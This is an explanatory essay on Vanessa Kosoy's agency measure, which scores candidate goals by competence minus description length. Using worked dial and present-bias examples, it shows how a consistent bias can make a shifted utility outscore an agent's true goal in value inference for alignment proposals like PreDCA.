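# Description length against apparent competence: can a complexity penalty keep a biased agent's true goal from being misread?

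## What does the score measure, and why does it have two terms?

A formal measure of agency is a rule for judging, from a system's behaviour, how far the system acts as if it has a goal and what that goal is. Economists already infer preferences from purchases, and machine-learning researchers infer rewards from demonstrations. Such a measure would also be useful in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, because if a machine could infer a person's goal from their behaviour, nobody would have to write the goal down.

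Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, has proposed a measure that scores every candidate goal in bits. A goal scores higher when few ways of behaving would achieve it as well as the agent's actual behaviour does, and lower the more bits it takes to describe. But many of the mistakes people make are regular, and someone who errs in the same direction every time may look, by this kind of score, like an expert at a slightly different goal.

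### A goal that fits everything

A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every possible situation. A thermostat has a short policy, which is to turn the heat on below 19 degrees and off otherwise. A person's policy covers every sequence of things the person might see and do, including the great majority that never happen. A utility function, written U, describes a possible goal by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Following a policy leads to an outcome, or to a spread of outcomes whose values can be averaged, so a utility function also ranks policies. U(π) is the value that policy π achieves. In a worked example, we stipulate the agent's true goal, U0, and then check whether the measure identifies it.

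Every policy maximizes some utility function, so we can't identify an agent's goal just by finding a utility function that its policy maximizes. Rohin Shah explains why in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. For any policy, let the utility of an action be 1 if the policy would take that action in that situation, and 0 otherwise. The policy then earns the maximum in every situation. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, which maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the creature does. AI Impacts also notes that the point predates Shah.

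We call this the exact-copy utility. Kosoy treats it as a serious obstacle in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the overview of her research programme. She adds that the policy is optimal under this utility whatever the agent believes about the world. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued from constructions of this type that behaviour alone cannot reveal a utility function. Kosoy holds that it can, but her case depends on the extra assumption that some utility functions are more contrived than others and that we can measure how contrived they are.

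### Charging for length

Suppose Alice has a large, varied basket of fruit and vegetables. She takes out an apple, then a pomegranate, then a strawberry, then a tomato. One utility function that fits her choices rewards picking those four items in that order. Another rewards picking red things. Both fit without error, but most people would say Alice wants red things. Describing the first function requires listing all her choices, whereas describing the second requires only naming a colour.

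Description length, K, makes the contrast exact. K(U), also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs U. Changing the programming language changes K(U) by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever U is. This matters little for long descriptions, but for short ones a constant of twenty bits may exceed the whole difference between two candidates. No algorithm can compute K in general. Kosoy accepts this kind of limitation. She offers her formulas as a specification for a practical method to approximate, and leaves that method to later work.

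Giving each utility function U the weight 2^(−K(U)) turns description lengths into prior probabilities, and each additional bit halves the weight. This weight can be read as the probability that coin tosses produce a particular program of K(U) bits.

Description length alone cannot identify an agent's goal. One of the shortest utility functions gives every outcome the same number, and every policy maximizes it. A search for the shortest utility function that makes the behaviour optimal would therefore return this one for Alice, the twitching creature and a stone.

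### Counting the policies that do as well

"Red things" differs from "everything is equally good" in that a person picking at random would seldom get as many red things as Alice does. Kosoy's other term puts a number on "seldom". It requires a policy prior, the probability distribution from which one draws comparison policies. The prior may be uniform or may give more weight to policies with short programs, and the choice turns out to matter. The performance class of U consists of all policies that do at least as well by U as the observed policy does. Write A for the observed policy and π for a policy drawn from the policy prior. The agent's competence by U is then

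g(U) = −log2 Pr[ U(π) ≥ U(A) ]

If half of all random policies match the agent, g is 1 bit. If one in a thousand does, g is about 10 bits, and if one in a million does, g is about 20 bits.

The observed policy always belongs to its own performance class, so the probability is at least the prior probability of that single policy. This puts a ceiling on g. The exact-copy utility reaches the ceiling because no other policy does everything that A does. Scoring competence without a penalty for description length therefore gives the empty answer again.

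The score comes from Definition 1.6 of Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (late 2021), where it is called "physicalist intelligence". They define it relative to a policy prior, a loss function and a prior over the ways the world might be, since how well a policy does depends on the world it runs in. The formula above holds that last prior fixed and omits the machinery for locating an agent inside a universe.

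Kosoy and Appel work with losses, where lower is better, so the performance class contains the policies whose loss is at most the agent's. With utilities, it contains the policies whose utility is at least the agent's. An early public summary replaced losses with utilities but did not reverse the inequality. A reader objected that a good agent would then get a probability close to 1, and hence almost no competence, and the summary's author corrected the formula. The minus sign in front of the logarithm does not require a second reversal, because it only turns a small probability into a large number.

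Counting ties also matters. If the performance class included only policies that do strictly better, it would be empty for an optimal policy. That policy's competence would then be infinite under every utility function it maximizes, including one that assigns every outcome the same value.

### Both terms in bits

Kosoy combines the two quantities into a probability that the agent has utility function U:

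Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[ U(π) ≥ U(A) ]

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A short description makes the top of the fraction large, and a small performance class makes the bottom small. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log2 Pr[U] = g(U) − K(U) + constant

The constant is the same for every candidate, so it drops out of any comparison. The total score is then g(U) − K(U), and the candidate with the highest total is the inferred goal. An extra bit of description lowers the total unless it cuts the probability of the performance class by at least half. A lead of n bits between two candidates means odds of 2^n to 1.

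Alice's basket can illustrate the trade-off with numbers. None of these figures comes from Kosoy; the sizes are assumptions, and the rest is calculated from the definitions. The basket holds 16 kinds of produce, with plenty of each, and four of the kinds are red. Alice picks four times, so a policy is a list of four picks. There are 16^4 = 65,536 such lists, all equally likely under a uniform policy prior. Naming one of 16 kinds takes 4 bits, and naming one of eight colours takes 3. These bit counts leave out any overhead that all the descriptions share.

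| Candidate utility function | Policies that do at least as well as Alice | Competence g | Length K | Total g − K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All picks are equally good | 65,536 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The more red things, the better | 256 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Apple, pomegranate, strawberry, tomato, in that order | 1 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

"Red things" beats either rival by 5 bits, or odds of 32 to 1. Alice has twice the competence when measured by the exact list, but the length of the list's description offsets all of it. Each pick written into the list makes the performance class sixteen times smaller, which adds 4 bits of competence, but also makes the description 4 bits longer.

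Alice's four picks also happen to be in alphabetical order. Consider the utility function "red things in strict alphabetical order", which is satisfied only if all four picks comply. Only Alice's list satisfies it, so g is 16 bits. Its length is 3 bits for the colour plus whatever the alphabetical clause adds. If the clause adds less than 8 bits, this candidate scores better than "red things", at least with a uniform policy prior. The calculation is the same whether Alice cares about alphabetical order, follows it out of habit, or produced it by chance.

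The total also helps to decide whether a system is an agent. A utility function that ranks nothing gives any system a total of roughly zero, so only a clearly positive best total is a sign that attributing a goal to the system shortens the description of its behaviour. A table, for example, does extremely well by a utility function that favours being exactly that table, but this function has to include a complete description of the table, which cancels the gain.

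The formula for Pr[U] is only roughly Bayes' rule, with 2^(−K(U)) as the prior and the inverse of the performance-class probability as the likelihood. A likelihood has to come from some account of how an agent with goal U would behave, and its values over all possible policies have to add up to 1. These values do not. Suppose U takes just two values and a fraction p of policies achieves the higher one. Dividing each policy's prior probability by the probability of its performance class and summing gives 1 for the successful policies and 1 − p for the others, or 2 − p in all. The excess is small in this case, and in most comparisons it will shift the score by very little. The more serious problem is that the formula doesn't describe how an agent that wants U comes to fall short of the best policy for U. It accounts for how far down the ranking the agent landed, but not for the reason.

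### What the measure was for

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a theory of how an AI system might reason about a universe that contains the system itself. In the April 2022 podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told the host, Daniel Filan, that the usual models of an ideal agent describe the world as a stream of the agent's own observations, which is not how physics describes it. Kosoy wanted hypotheses that describe the universe from a bird's-eye view, in which the agent then looks for the places where its own source code is running. The same method can find other programs that the universe runs, and a measure of agency can identify which of them are agents.

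In 2022 Kosoy used these parts to build an alignment proposal called Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA). An AI system that follows it first looks for its precursors, meaning agents that could have prevented it from existing. These include the person who switched it on, that person's cat (which could have gnawed through the power cable) and distant aliens (who could have invaded long ago). The system then tries to identify its user among the precursors, using criteria that include closeness in the chain of causes and competence. Competence matters because a precursor whose g lies far above the human range is probably not the user. It might be a hypothetical superintelligence that simulates the system's world to make the system believe that it lives inside the simulation.

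Once the system has settled on a user, it infers the user's utility function from the user's policy and acts to maximize it. It uses the policy from before the system existed, so it gains nothing by altering the user afterwards. It also receives no instructions or rewards from the user, so it has no such channel to tamper with. This design therefore depends heavily on the inference step. If the wrong utility function gets the best total score, the system will pursue it, with abilities that may greatly exceed the user's.

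Kosoy later renamed the proposal Physicalist Superimitation in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, and a later note there changes the name to Computational Superimitation. "Superimitation" refers to the aim that the system should pursue the same goals as the person it observes, but significantly better. Kosoy also tentatively defines a successor to the measure, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure. It keeps the same structure, with one term for doing well by a utility function and another that counts against contrived readings. She notes that the exact-copy utility will typically fail the new measure's test.

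### The hope that simplicity filters out mistakes

To serve a person's goals better than the person does, a system has to tell those goals from the person's mistakes. Kosoy's measure allows for imperfect people, since g can take any finite value, and random mistakes only lower it. A consistent bias, which departs from the best action according to a rule, is harder to tell from a goal. For example, a cook with a shaky hand adds too much salt on some days and too little on others, while a cook with a consistent bias adds the same extra pinch every time.

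The case for PreDCA answers this with the argument that a person's values correspond to something real in the physical world. A utility function that also included the person's shortcomings and biases would not, so it would take longer to describe. Preferring short utility functions should therefore select the values without the biases. No theorem guarantees this, and the claim that the biased version is more complex is itself a conjecture.

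A preference for short descriptions does not always favour the goal we would want, as a reader pointed out in an objection to PreDCA. One possible goal is happiness defined as a certain chemical state of the brain. Another is happiness as people would understand it if they were much wiser, which excludes keeping brains in vats and dosing them. An ordinary person's behaviour probably serves both about equally well, so the two goals score nearly the same on competence, and the chemical one wins because its description is shorter.

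When an agent is biased, the hope is that its true goal has a shorter description than a misreading of it. The cook's probably does, since "food that tastes right" should be shorter than "food that tastes right, plus a pinch of salt". The longer description is a shifted utility, Ub, which is the true goal altered so that the biased behaviour becomes the best behaviour. But the score also has a term for apparent competence, and that term favours Ub, because under Ub the cook never makes a mistake.

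## How can a steady mistake pass for skill at a different goal?

An agent sets a dial with 16 positions in a circle. Each day one position is best, and utility falls by one for each step between the dial's setting and that position, in either direction. The agent knows the best position but always sets the dial one step too high. If 7 is best, it chooses 8, and if 16 is best, it chooses 1.

We stipulate that the agent's true goal, U0, is to be as close as possible to the best position, and that the extra step is a mistake. The shifted utility, Ub, is the same function moved one step round the dial, so it peaks one step above the best position. Each day's best position is fixed in advance, so a policy is a list of settings, one for each day. The policy prior gives every list the same probability. We invented the dial example, but the numbers below follow from Kosoy's definition of the score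 and one assumption about description length.

### One day at the dial

On a single day there are 16 possible settings. Under the shifted utility, only the agent's own setting reaches the top value, so the performance class is 1 in 16 and g is 4 bits. Under the true goal, the best position and its two neighbours all do at least as well as the agent's setting, so the class is 3 in 16 and g is 2.4 bits. The agent therefore appears 1.6 bits more competent at the shifted utility than at its true goal.

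The agent is good at its true goal: it is only one step off, while a random setting is four steps off on average. But it is perfect at the shifted goal, and this difference in performance accounts for the shifted goal's lead of 1.6 bits.

The other term is the penalty for complexity. Suppose Ub takes 10 more bits to describe than U0, with 4 bits to state the size of the shift on a 16-position dial and 6 for the instruction to add it. After one day, the true goal is then ahead by 8.4 bits in the total score, or odds of about 340 to 1. The biased version of the goal is more complex, as the case for PreDCA supposes, and the penalty is large enough here to keep it from being mistaken for the true goal.

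### Adding more days

The agent's behaviour remains the only optimum under the shifted utility, however many days it runs. One in 16^n possible lists matches it over n days, so g is 4n bits.

Under the true goal, the agent's errors over n days add up to n steps, so every list with a total error of n steps or less does at least as well as the agent's. Over two days, 13 of the 256 possible lists meet this condition. One is perfect, eight are off by one or two steps on a single day, and four, including the agent's own, are off by one step on both days.

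In general, suppose a list has errors on exactly k of the n days, and let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k things from n.

- There are C(n, k) ways to choose the days with errors.
- Each error can go up or down, which gives 2^k combinations.
- The sizes of the k errors must add up to n or less. Their running totals are k different whole numbers between 1 and n, so there are again C(n, k) possibilities.

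Multiplying these and adding up over k gives the size of the performance class:

number of lists = Σ C(n, k)² · 2^k, for k from 0 to n

For four days the terms are 1, 32, 144, 128 and 16, which add up to 321. For five days the sum is 1,683. These sums are the central Delannoy numbers, which the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists under *Central Delannoy numbers*. They are usually defined as the number of paths from one corner of a square grid to the opposite corner by steps north, east or northeast. *Objects Counted by the Central Delannoy Numbers* (Sulanke, 2003) describes 29 things that these numbers count.

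From day 8 onwards, the formula gives slightly too many lists, because eight steps up and eight steps down lead to the same position on a 16-position dial and the formula counts that position twice. The correct number is 8 lower than the Delannoy number for eight days and 171 lower for nine. The table uses the corrected counts, but the leads are the same to one decimal place either way.

| Days | Lists that do at least as well by the true goal | g by the true goal | g by the shifted utility | Competence lead of the shifted utility | Higher total if the shift costs 10 bits | Higher total if the shift costs 20 bits |
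|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.4 | 4 | 1.6 | True goal | True goal |
| 2 | 13 | 4.3 | 8 | 3.7 | True goal | True goal |
| 3 | 63 | 6.0 | 12 | 6.0 | True goal | True goal |
| 4 | 321 | 7.7 | 16 | 8.3 | True goal | True goal |
| 5 | 1,683 | 9.3 | 20 | 10.7 | Shifted utility | True goal |
| 6 | 8,989 | 10.9 | 24 | 13.1 | Shifted utility | True goal |
| 7 | 48,639 | 12.4 | 28 | 15.6 | Shifted utility | True goal |
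| 8 | 265,721 | 14.0 | 32 | 18.0 | Shifted utility | True goal |
| 9 | 1,462,392 | 15.5 | 36 | 20.5 | Shifted utility | Shifted utility |

The lead is the base-2 logarithm of the number of lists in the second column, because the 16^n possible lists are common to both candidates and cancel out. If the shift adds 10 bits of description length, the shifted utility becomes the favourite once more than 2^10 = 1,024 lists do as well as the agent by the true goal. After four days 321 lists do, and the true goal is still the favourite at about 3 to 1. After five days 1,683 do, and the shifted utility is the favourite at 1.6 to 1. By day 9 the odds in its favour are above 1,400 to 1.

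The agent never looks incompetent when judged by its true goal, U0. After five days, only about one list in 620 does as well by that goal. If U0 were the only candidate, the agent would score as a fairly skilled dial-setter with a real aim. U0 is rejected because the other candidate fits the agent's behavior better.

### The penalty applies once

The shifted utility needs only a short program that runs the program for U0 and moves the answer by one step. That program has the same length whether the agent turns the dial for four days or four thousand, since "one above the best position" covers every day. But the competence lead grows each day. Central Delannoy numbers grow in the long run by a factor of 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83, per step (MathWorld gives the logarithm of this constant), so each additional day adds about 2.54 bits to the shifted utility's lead. The correction for the circle doesn't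 change the second decimal.

The exact list of Alice's picks never gained an advantage, because its description grew as fast as its competence. The shifted utility for the dial also gains 4 bits of competence with each repetition, but its description stays the same length. By this score, a rule that generates the agent's settings is a good explanation even when part of the rule is a mistake, while a list of the settings is a bad one for the same reason that Alice's list was.

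A longer description of the shift therefore only postpones the reversal. If the shift takes 10 bits to describe, the reversal comes on day 5. At 20 bits it comes on day 9, at 100 bits on day 41, and at 1,000 bits after about 13 months. A different programming language could change the number of bits, and with it the day of the reversal, but couldn't prevent the reversal.

Kosoy's definition takes the whole policy as given, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so n is the number of occasions the policy covers, not the number of days observed so far. Suppose the agent reads the best position from a display each morning, and all 16 readings are equally likely. A policy for a single day then needs 16 entries, one for each reading. Averaging the utility over the readings gives the same count as summing it over 16 days, and roughly 250 billion policies do at least as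 well as the agent by the true goal. The shifted utility already has a competence lead of about 38 bits on the first morning. A person's policy covers vastly more situations, so if a bias affects all of them, the early rows of the table may never apply.

How fast the lead grows also depends on how near misses count toward the true goal. If only exact hits on the best position count, the agent never scores, so every list is at least as good as its own, g is zero, and the lead grows by the full 4 bits a day. A 10-bit penalty outweighs this lead for only two days. If utility instead falls with the square of the distance, one large error lowers it more than several small ones. Fewer lists then do at least as well as the agent's (333 after five days and 1,341 after six), and the reversal comes on day 6 instead of day 5.

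The lead must grow as the mistake is repeated, as long as the true goal adds up the results of separate days. On each day, at least two settings do at least as well as the agent's choice, namely that choice and the better one it missed. Each repetition therefore at least doubles the number of lists in the performance class, which adds at least one bit to the lead.

When Kosoy outlined PreDCA, she accepted that an imperfect agent's utility function would be somewhat ambiguous. She suspected that one could settle the ambiguity arbitrarily, or perhaps with a risk-averse rule. That seems reasonable if the candidate goals lie evenly around the true one. For the dial they don't, and a single goal scores highest, the one with the mistake built in.

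### A human bias that repeats

The dial matters because people's mistakes are not mostly random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) stress in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that people depart from rationality in systematic ways and that the known biases number in the hundreds. Present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to costs and benefits that fall today, is convenient to compare with the dial because experimenters can measure how far a person's choice lies from their earlier plan. Someone with this bias plans to do a good share of a tedious job next Monday, but when Monday comes, they do a bit less and leave more for later.

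*Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) measured this with Berkeley students over seven weeks. Participants did deliberately dull work, transcribing rows of blurry, meaningless Greek letters and completing lines in the computer game Tetris. In the first week they used a slider to divide tasks between the second and third weeks, with up to 50 tasks on the earlier date. In the second week, when the earlier date had arrived, they made the same choices again without seeing their first answers. The experimenters carried out one choice picked from both sets, so any choice could count. Everyone also had to do ten tasks of each kind before choosing, so they knew how boring the work was.

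A week ahead, the 80 participants in the main sample assigned an average of 26.59 tasks to the earlier date. On the day itself they assigned 24.12, about 9 percent fewer. Economists express this kind of bias as a number β, which multiplies all future costs and benefits. A β of 1 means no bias, and a lower β means the future counts for less. Augenblick and colleagues estimated β for effort at 0.888, so participants gave later work about 11 percent less weight than work due immediately.

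The planned number of tasks corresponds to the best position on the dial, and the number chosen on the day corresponds to the agent's setting. The average cut was about a twentieth of the slider's range, which is close to the dial agent's error of a sixteenth of the circle. The shift also has a short description. Stating β to two decimals takes about 7 bits, and the program needs one more clause to apply β to everything that does not happen today. Adding that clause to the utility function turns cutting back on the day from a mistake into exactly what the person wants.

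We can roughly estimate the competence lead for a participant whose plans lie near the middle of the slider and who cuts each of them by exactly two tasks. We assume that utility falls by one for each task away from the plan, as on the dial. Five of the slider's 51 positions are within two tasks of the plan, and participants made ten such choices on the day in the first half of the experiment. At least 5^10 lists of ten choices therefore score as well as the participant's under the plan utility, but only the participant's own list scores as well under the shifted utility, "two below the plan". After a single session, the shifted utility leads by at least 23 bits, which is enough to overcome even the 20-bit penalty in the table.

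Real participants were less regular than this. The average combines people who erred in opposite directions. The estimates put 56 percent of participants on the present-biased side and 29 percent on the other, where people did more on the day than they had planned. The effect was also weaker in the second half of the experiment, which repeated the first. Over both halves, the cut was 1.59 tasks, or about 6 percent, which implies a cut of only around 0.7 tasks in the second half. Either the participants learned something or the first figure was a little high. If the bias fades with practice, it matches the dial less closely, because the dial's error never changes.

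Later experiments nevertheless found a bias of similar size or larger. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) had 100 participants choose how much transcription to do at various wages, also over seven weeks. Participants chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was set for any future date, and the estimate of β was 0.83. In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, an online experiment, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found a 14 percent gap between work on the same day and work on a future day.

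People's choices on the day may show what they really want, and the earlier plan may have been wishful thinking. This question doesn't arise for the dial, because we stipulated the answer, but it is a serious one for people. Augenblick and colleagues have some evidence that favours the plan. They offered participants a chance to make it more likely that one of their earlier choices would count instead of a later one, and 59 percent accepted when the offer was free. The people who had shown present bias were the ones who tended to accept. This evidence is limited because demand disappeared once the offer had a price. If the policy contains no such offers, the score can be based only on behaviour on the day, which fits either reading.

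Present bias is also limited to certain kinds of choice. The same participants showed almost none when they divided money between dates, with β estimates of 0.974 and 0.988. A shifted utility that covers both kinds of choice must therefore apply the discount to effort and hardly at all to money. This makes it longer, perhaps by another 10 or 20 bits, but its length is still counted only once, however many tedious tasks the person puts off.

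## When does the complexity penalty still favour the true goal?

The dial agent makes the same mistake every day, but many mistakes are less regular. People sometimes forget an appointment, or misjudge a distance by a different amount each time. A shifted utility that builds in such mistakes has to describe them one by one, so its description may grow as fast as its competence. We can use the definition of the score to work out which mistakes the penalty can handle. We keep the policy prior uniform, so competence depends only on how many policies do at least as well as the agent's.

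### The break-even rule

Let N be the number of possible policies and |C(U)| the number in the performance class of U. Competence by U is then log2 N − log2 |C(U)|, and the total score is

total(U) = log2 N − log2 |C(U)| − K(U)

The first term is the same for every candidate. A rival U therefore beats the true goal U0 exactly when

log2( |C(U0)| / |C(U)| ) > K(U) − K(U0)

The left side is the number of times the rival halves the performance class, and the right side is the number of extra bits in the rival's description. A rival that takes ten more bits has to make the class more than 1,024 times smaller to be favoured over the true goal.

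Every performance class contains at least one policy, so a rival can gain at most log2 |C(U0)| bits of competence over the true goal. A rival whose description is longer than the true goal's by more than that cannot win. If an agent comes close to the best possible result, its performance class is small, and only rivals that add very little to the true goal's description can beat it.

The rule also covers rivals that are simpler than the true goal. The right side is then negative, and a rival that is ten bits shorter wins unless its performance class is at least 1,024 times as large as the true goal's. So the true goal can lose to a more complicated goal that fits the behaviour much better or to a simpler one that fits almost as well.

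### The score as the length of a message

The total score also measures the length of a message. Suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver the agent's policy, A. The receiver already knows which policies are possible and which position is best on each day. The sender first transmits a program for some utility function U, which takes K(U) bits. The receiver runs it and ranks all the policies from best to worst. The sender then transmits A's place in the ranking. Every policy ranked above A does at least as well as A, so the place is at most |C(U)|, and stating it takes about log2 |C(U)| bits. The whole message has length

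K(U) + log2 |C(U)|

and the total score is log2 N minus this length. The utility function with the highest total is the one that gives the shortest message.

After five days at the dial, the message based on the true goal needs 10.7 bits on top of K(U0) to identify the agent's list, while the message based on the shifted utility needs only the 10 bits for the shift.

Statisticians call such a message a two-part code. Choosing the hypothesis that gives the shortest one is the simplest form of the minimum description length principle. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates it with points on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large deviations to list. A polynomial with enough coefficients passes through every point, but its coefficients take many bits. A cubic leaves small deviations and gives a shorter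 total description than either. The utility function that values everything equally is like the straight line, and the exact-copy utility is like the polynomial that passes through every point.

In this tradition, as Grünwald explains, noise is whatever remains to be encoded after the model has been stated. It depends only on the chosen model and the data, not on any fact about the source. Applied to goals, this definition makes an agent's mistakes the bits in the second part of the message. The dial agent's daily extra step can be described with ten bits in the first part, which leaves nothing for the second part, so by this standard the agent makes no mistakes.

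The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed in 1974 to found statistics on similar ideas, and Vereshchagin and Vitányi worked out much of the theory in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*. Their data are a string of bits, and a model is any finite set of strings that contains it. They show that, under a limit on the set's complexity, the set that gives the shortest two-part message is also, approximately, the one in which the data are most typical. Data are typical of a set if nobody can describe them much more briefly than by giving their position in it. According to a historical survey, *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), Kolmogorov suggested three such measures on three occasions, and they later turned out to be equivalent up to logarithmic terms.

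These results apply to goals because any set of policies is the performance class of some utility function, namely the one that gives 1 to every policy in the set and 0 to the rest. They also explain why the method can miss a true goal. Vereshchagin and Vitányi imagine 100,000 flips of a fair coin that all come up 0. They argue that a method that named a fair coin as the source would be a bad one, even though its answer would be true. They want a model for which the data look typical, whether or not it is the real cause. That makes sense in statistics, but the dial agent's true goal is like the fair coin and its daily mistake is like the run of zeros, so the method can reject the goal even though it is true.

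If one of the candidate distributions generated the data, minimum description length should identify it once there are enough data. Grünwald treats this requirement as a sanity check on the method. The check does not protect a biased agent's goal from being misread, because the agent's policy is not a random draw from the performance class of that goal.

### How far behind can the true goal fall?

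We can now bound how far the true goal trails the best rival. K(A | U0) is the length of the shortest program that outputs A given U0 as input, and K(U0 | A) is the length of the shortest program that outputs U0 given A.

1. K(A) is the length of the shortest description of the policy, so no two-part message can be shorter than K(A). No candidate's total can therefore exceed log2 N − K(A).
2. The true goal's total is log2 N − log2 |C(U0)| − K(U0). It trails the best rival by at most K(U0) + log2 |C(U0)| − K(A).
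3. Describing the goal and then the policy takes as many bits as describing the policy and then the goal, so K(U0) + K(A | U0) = K(A) + K(U0 | A).
4. Substituting this into step 2 gives

gap ≤ [ log2 |C(U0)| − K(A | U0) ] + K(U0 | A)

Steps 1 and 3 hold to within terms that grow with the logarithm of the lengths involved. Vereshchagin and Vitányi state the same split for finite sets, but the application to utility functions is ours.

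The bracket compares the policy with a typical member of its performance class. Given the goal, a typical member has no description shorter than its place in the class, so the bracket is about zero. If the policy follows some further rule, K(A | U0) is smaller and the bracket grows. We can call the bracket's value the policy's excess regularity. The last term, K(U0 | A), which we can call the unrevealed part of the goal, is the number of bits still needed to specify the goal once the whole policy is known.

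For the agent that is one step too high every day, the unrevealed part is small, but the excess regularity and the shifted utility's lead both grow by 2.54 bits a day.

Excess regularity is rare if we count every policy equally. There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so at most one policy in 2^c can have a description c bits shorter than the one given by its place in the class. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, prove the corresponding result for probability distributions. A policy drawn at random from a goal's performance class therefore has less than a one in a thousand chance of having more than 10 bits of excess regularity. This is the best argument for expecting simplicity to filter out mistakes, because it applies to almost all the ways an agent could fall short. However, people don't pick their mistakes at random from this class.

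The true goal can't win by much, either. Vereshchagin and Shen show that one can move bits from the second part of the message to the first. Cutting the performance class in half and specifying which half contains the policy adds one bit to the description and removes one from the policy's place in the class. Repeated cuts lead to the exact-copy utility, and the total length stays the same except for a small overhead for the instruction to cut.

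This changes the example of Alice's basket, where we counted 16 bits for her exact list because we described it pick by pick. A shorter program specifies the colour red in 3 bits and then the list's place among the 256 all-red lists in 8. The exact list then takes 11 bits plus an instruction to combine the two parts, so "red things" leads by the length of that instruction rather than by 5 bits.

When several messages are equally short, Vereshchagin and Shen prefer the one with the larger set, because one can always cut a large set down but may be unable to recover a large, simple set from a small one. For goals, this means choosing the simplest utility function among the near-ties. Kosoy's formula contains no such rule, though the overhead also favours simpler utility functions. Below, we set aside these subdivisions of the true goal and compare it with rivals that build in a mistake or leave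 something out.

The logarithmic terms make the inequality inconclusive when the lead is small. A policy for 100 dial days takes 400 bits to write out, and the logarithm of 400 is about 9. We can't use the general theory to settle a lead of 5 bits, so we have to count the policies for particular rivals.

### Mistakes on five days in a hundred

Suppose the agent uses the dial for 100 days and is one step off on only five of them. Its total error is five steps. The true goal's performance class contains every list with a total error of five or less. To count these lists, choose k days for the errors, choose sizes that add up to at most five, and give each error a direction:

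Σ C(100, k) · C(5, k) · 2^k, for k from 0 to 5

The sum is 2,736,033,641, or about 2^31.3. Any rival that makes the agent's list the unique best one must do so with fewer than 31.3 extra bits.

If all five errors go up and fall on arbitrary days, the rival's description has to list those days. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five days from 100, so the list takes about 26.2 bits. The shift takes another 10 bits, as before, for a total of about 36. The true goal's description is about 5 bits shorter, which gives odds of 28 to 1 in its favour. The rival's description also needs bits to state how many days it lists, which this total leaves out.

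If the errors instead fall on every twentieth day, the rival can replace the list with a rule. We allow 7 bits for a number up to 100 and 6 for the instruction to shift only on days that are multiples of it. With the shift, the total is 23 bits, and the rival wins by about 8.

| Where the five mistakes fall | Extra bits for a rival that builds them in | Bits for the policy's place under the true goal | Shorter message |
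|---|---|---|---|
| Every twentieth day, always up | 23 | 31.3 | Rival, by about 8 bits |
| Arbitrary days, always up | 36 | 31.3 | True goal, by about 5 bits |
| Arbitrary days, up or down at random | 41 | 31.3 | True goal, by about 10 bits |

The agent makes the same number of errors of the same size in all three rows, so it is equally competent at its true goal, as measured by U0. Only the pattern of the errors differs. A person who overspends on five arbitrary days may be seen as wanting to save, while a person who overspends by the same amount on every payday looks like someone who wants to overspend.

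A rule can also be hard to see. The digits of π look random, but Grünwald points out that a short program generates them. If the agent erred on exactly the days whose digit in π is 0, the errors would seem to have no pattern, yet over a long enough record a rival containing the program for π would account for them. Since K is uncomputable, no test can show that a set of mistakes follows no short rule. A practical version of the score would use a more limited description language, as practical versions of minimum description length do. It might miss the rule about π, which would protect the true goal, but any usable language could express "one step up".

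The true goal's lead in the middle row doesn't last. All the agent's errors go up, whereas in a typical list with the same total error, about as many go down as up. Using this regularity saves roughly one bit per error. If errors continue at the same rate, the rival that lists the days catches up at about the tenth error, around day 200, or somewhat later if its description must also state how many days it lists.

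Another rival, which also needs no list of days, measures distance in one direction only, so one step too high counts as one step but one step too low counts as 15. After five errors in 100 days, only about 97 million lists do at least as well as the agent's by this measure, which is a gain of 4.8 bits. If the change adds 10 bits to the description, the gain offsets them at the eleventh error. The best setting under this rival is still the best position every day. A system that pursued it perfectly would therefore do just what the true goal requires, so choosing it over the true goal would do no harm.

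When the direction varies at random, as in the last row, the true goal is much safer. The rival's only advantage is that every error is exactly one step, and in a typical list with so few errors, nearly all of them are one step anyway. The rival gains about 0.002 bits a day, so it would need more than 5,000 days to close the gap.

### Mistakes in a random direction every day

That safety depends on the errors being rare. Suppose the agent is one step off every day, too high or too low at random, which most people would call noise. No shift in a fixed direction fits these errors, and a rival that listed the directions would need one more bit every day.

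But another rival can leave the directions out. Its utility is highest when the setting is one step from the best position, on either side. Two settings are therefore optimal each day, so its performance class contains 2^n lists after n days. The true goal's class is the same size as it was for the agent that always erred upwards, because distance from the best position doesn't depend on direction.

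After seven days the true goal's class holds 48,639 lists and the rival's holds 128, so the rival leads by 8.6 bits in competence. After eight days the classes hold 265,721 and 256, and the lead is 10.02 bits. If describing "one step away, on either side" takes 10 extra bits, the rival draws level on day 8, is ahead by about 2.8 to 1 on day 9, and continues to gain about 1.54 bits a day. For the agent that always erred upwards, the reversal came on day 5, so the random directions delay it by only three days.

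The regularity that remains is the size of the error. Over a long run, a typical member of the true goal's class whose errors average one step a day and follow no other rule hits the best position on about 41 percent of days, misses by one step on 34 percent, by two on 14 percent and by three or more on 10 percent. An agent with errors in these proportions, in no particular order, would have almost no excess regularity, and no rival that builds in its errors could beat the true goal by more than the logarithmic terms. But the agent that misses by exactly one step every day never hits the best position. This is puzzling in the same way as a person who always arrives five minutes early or five minutes late, and never on time.

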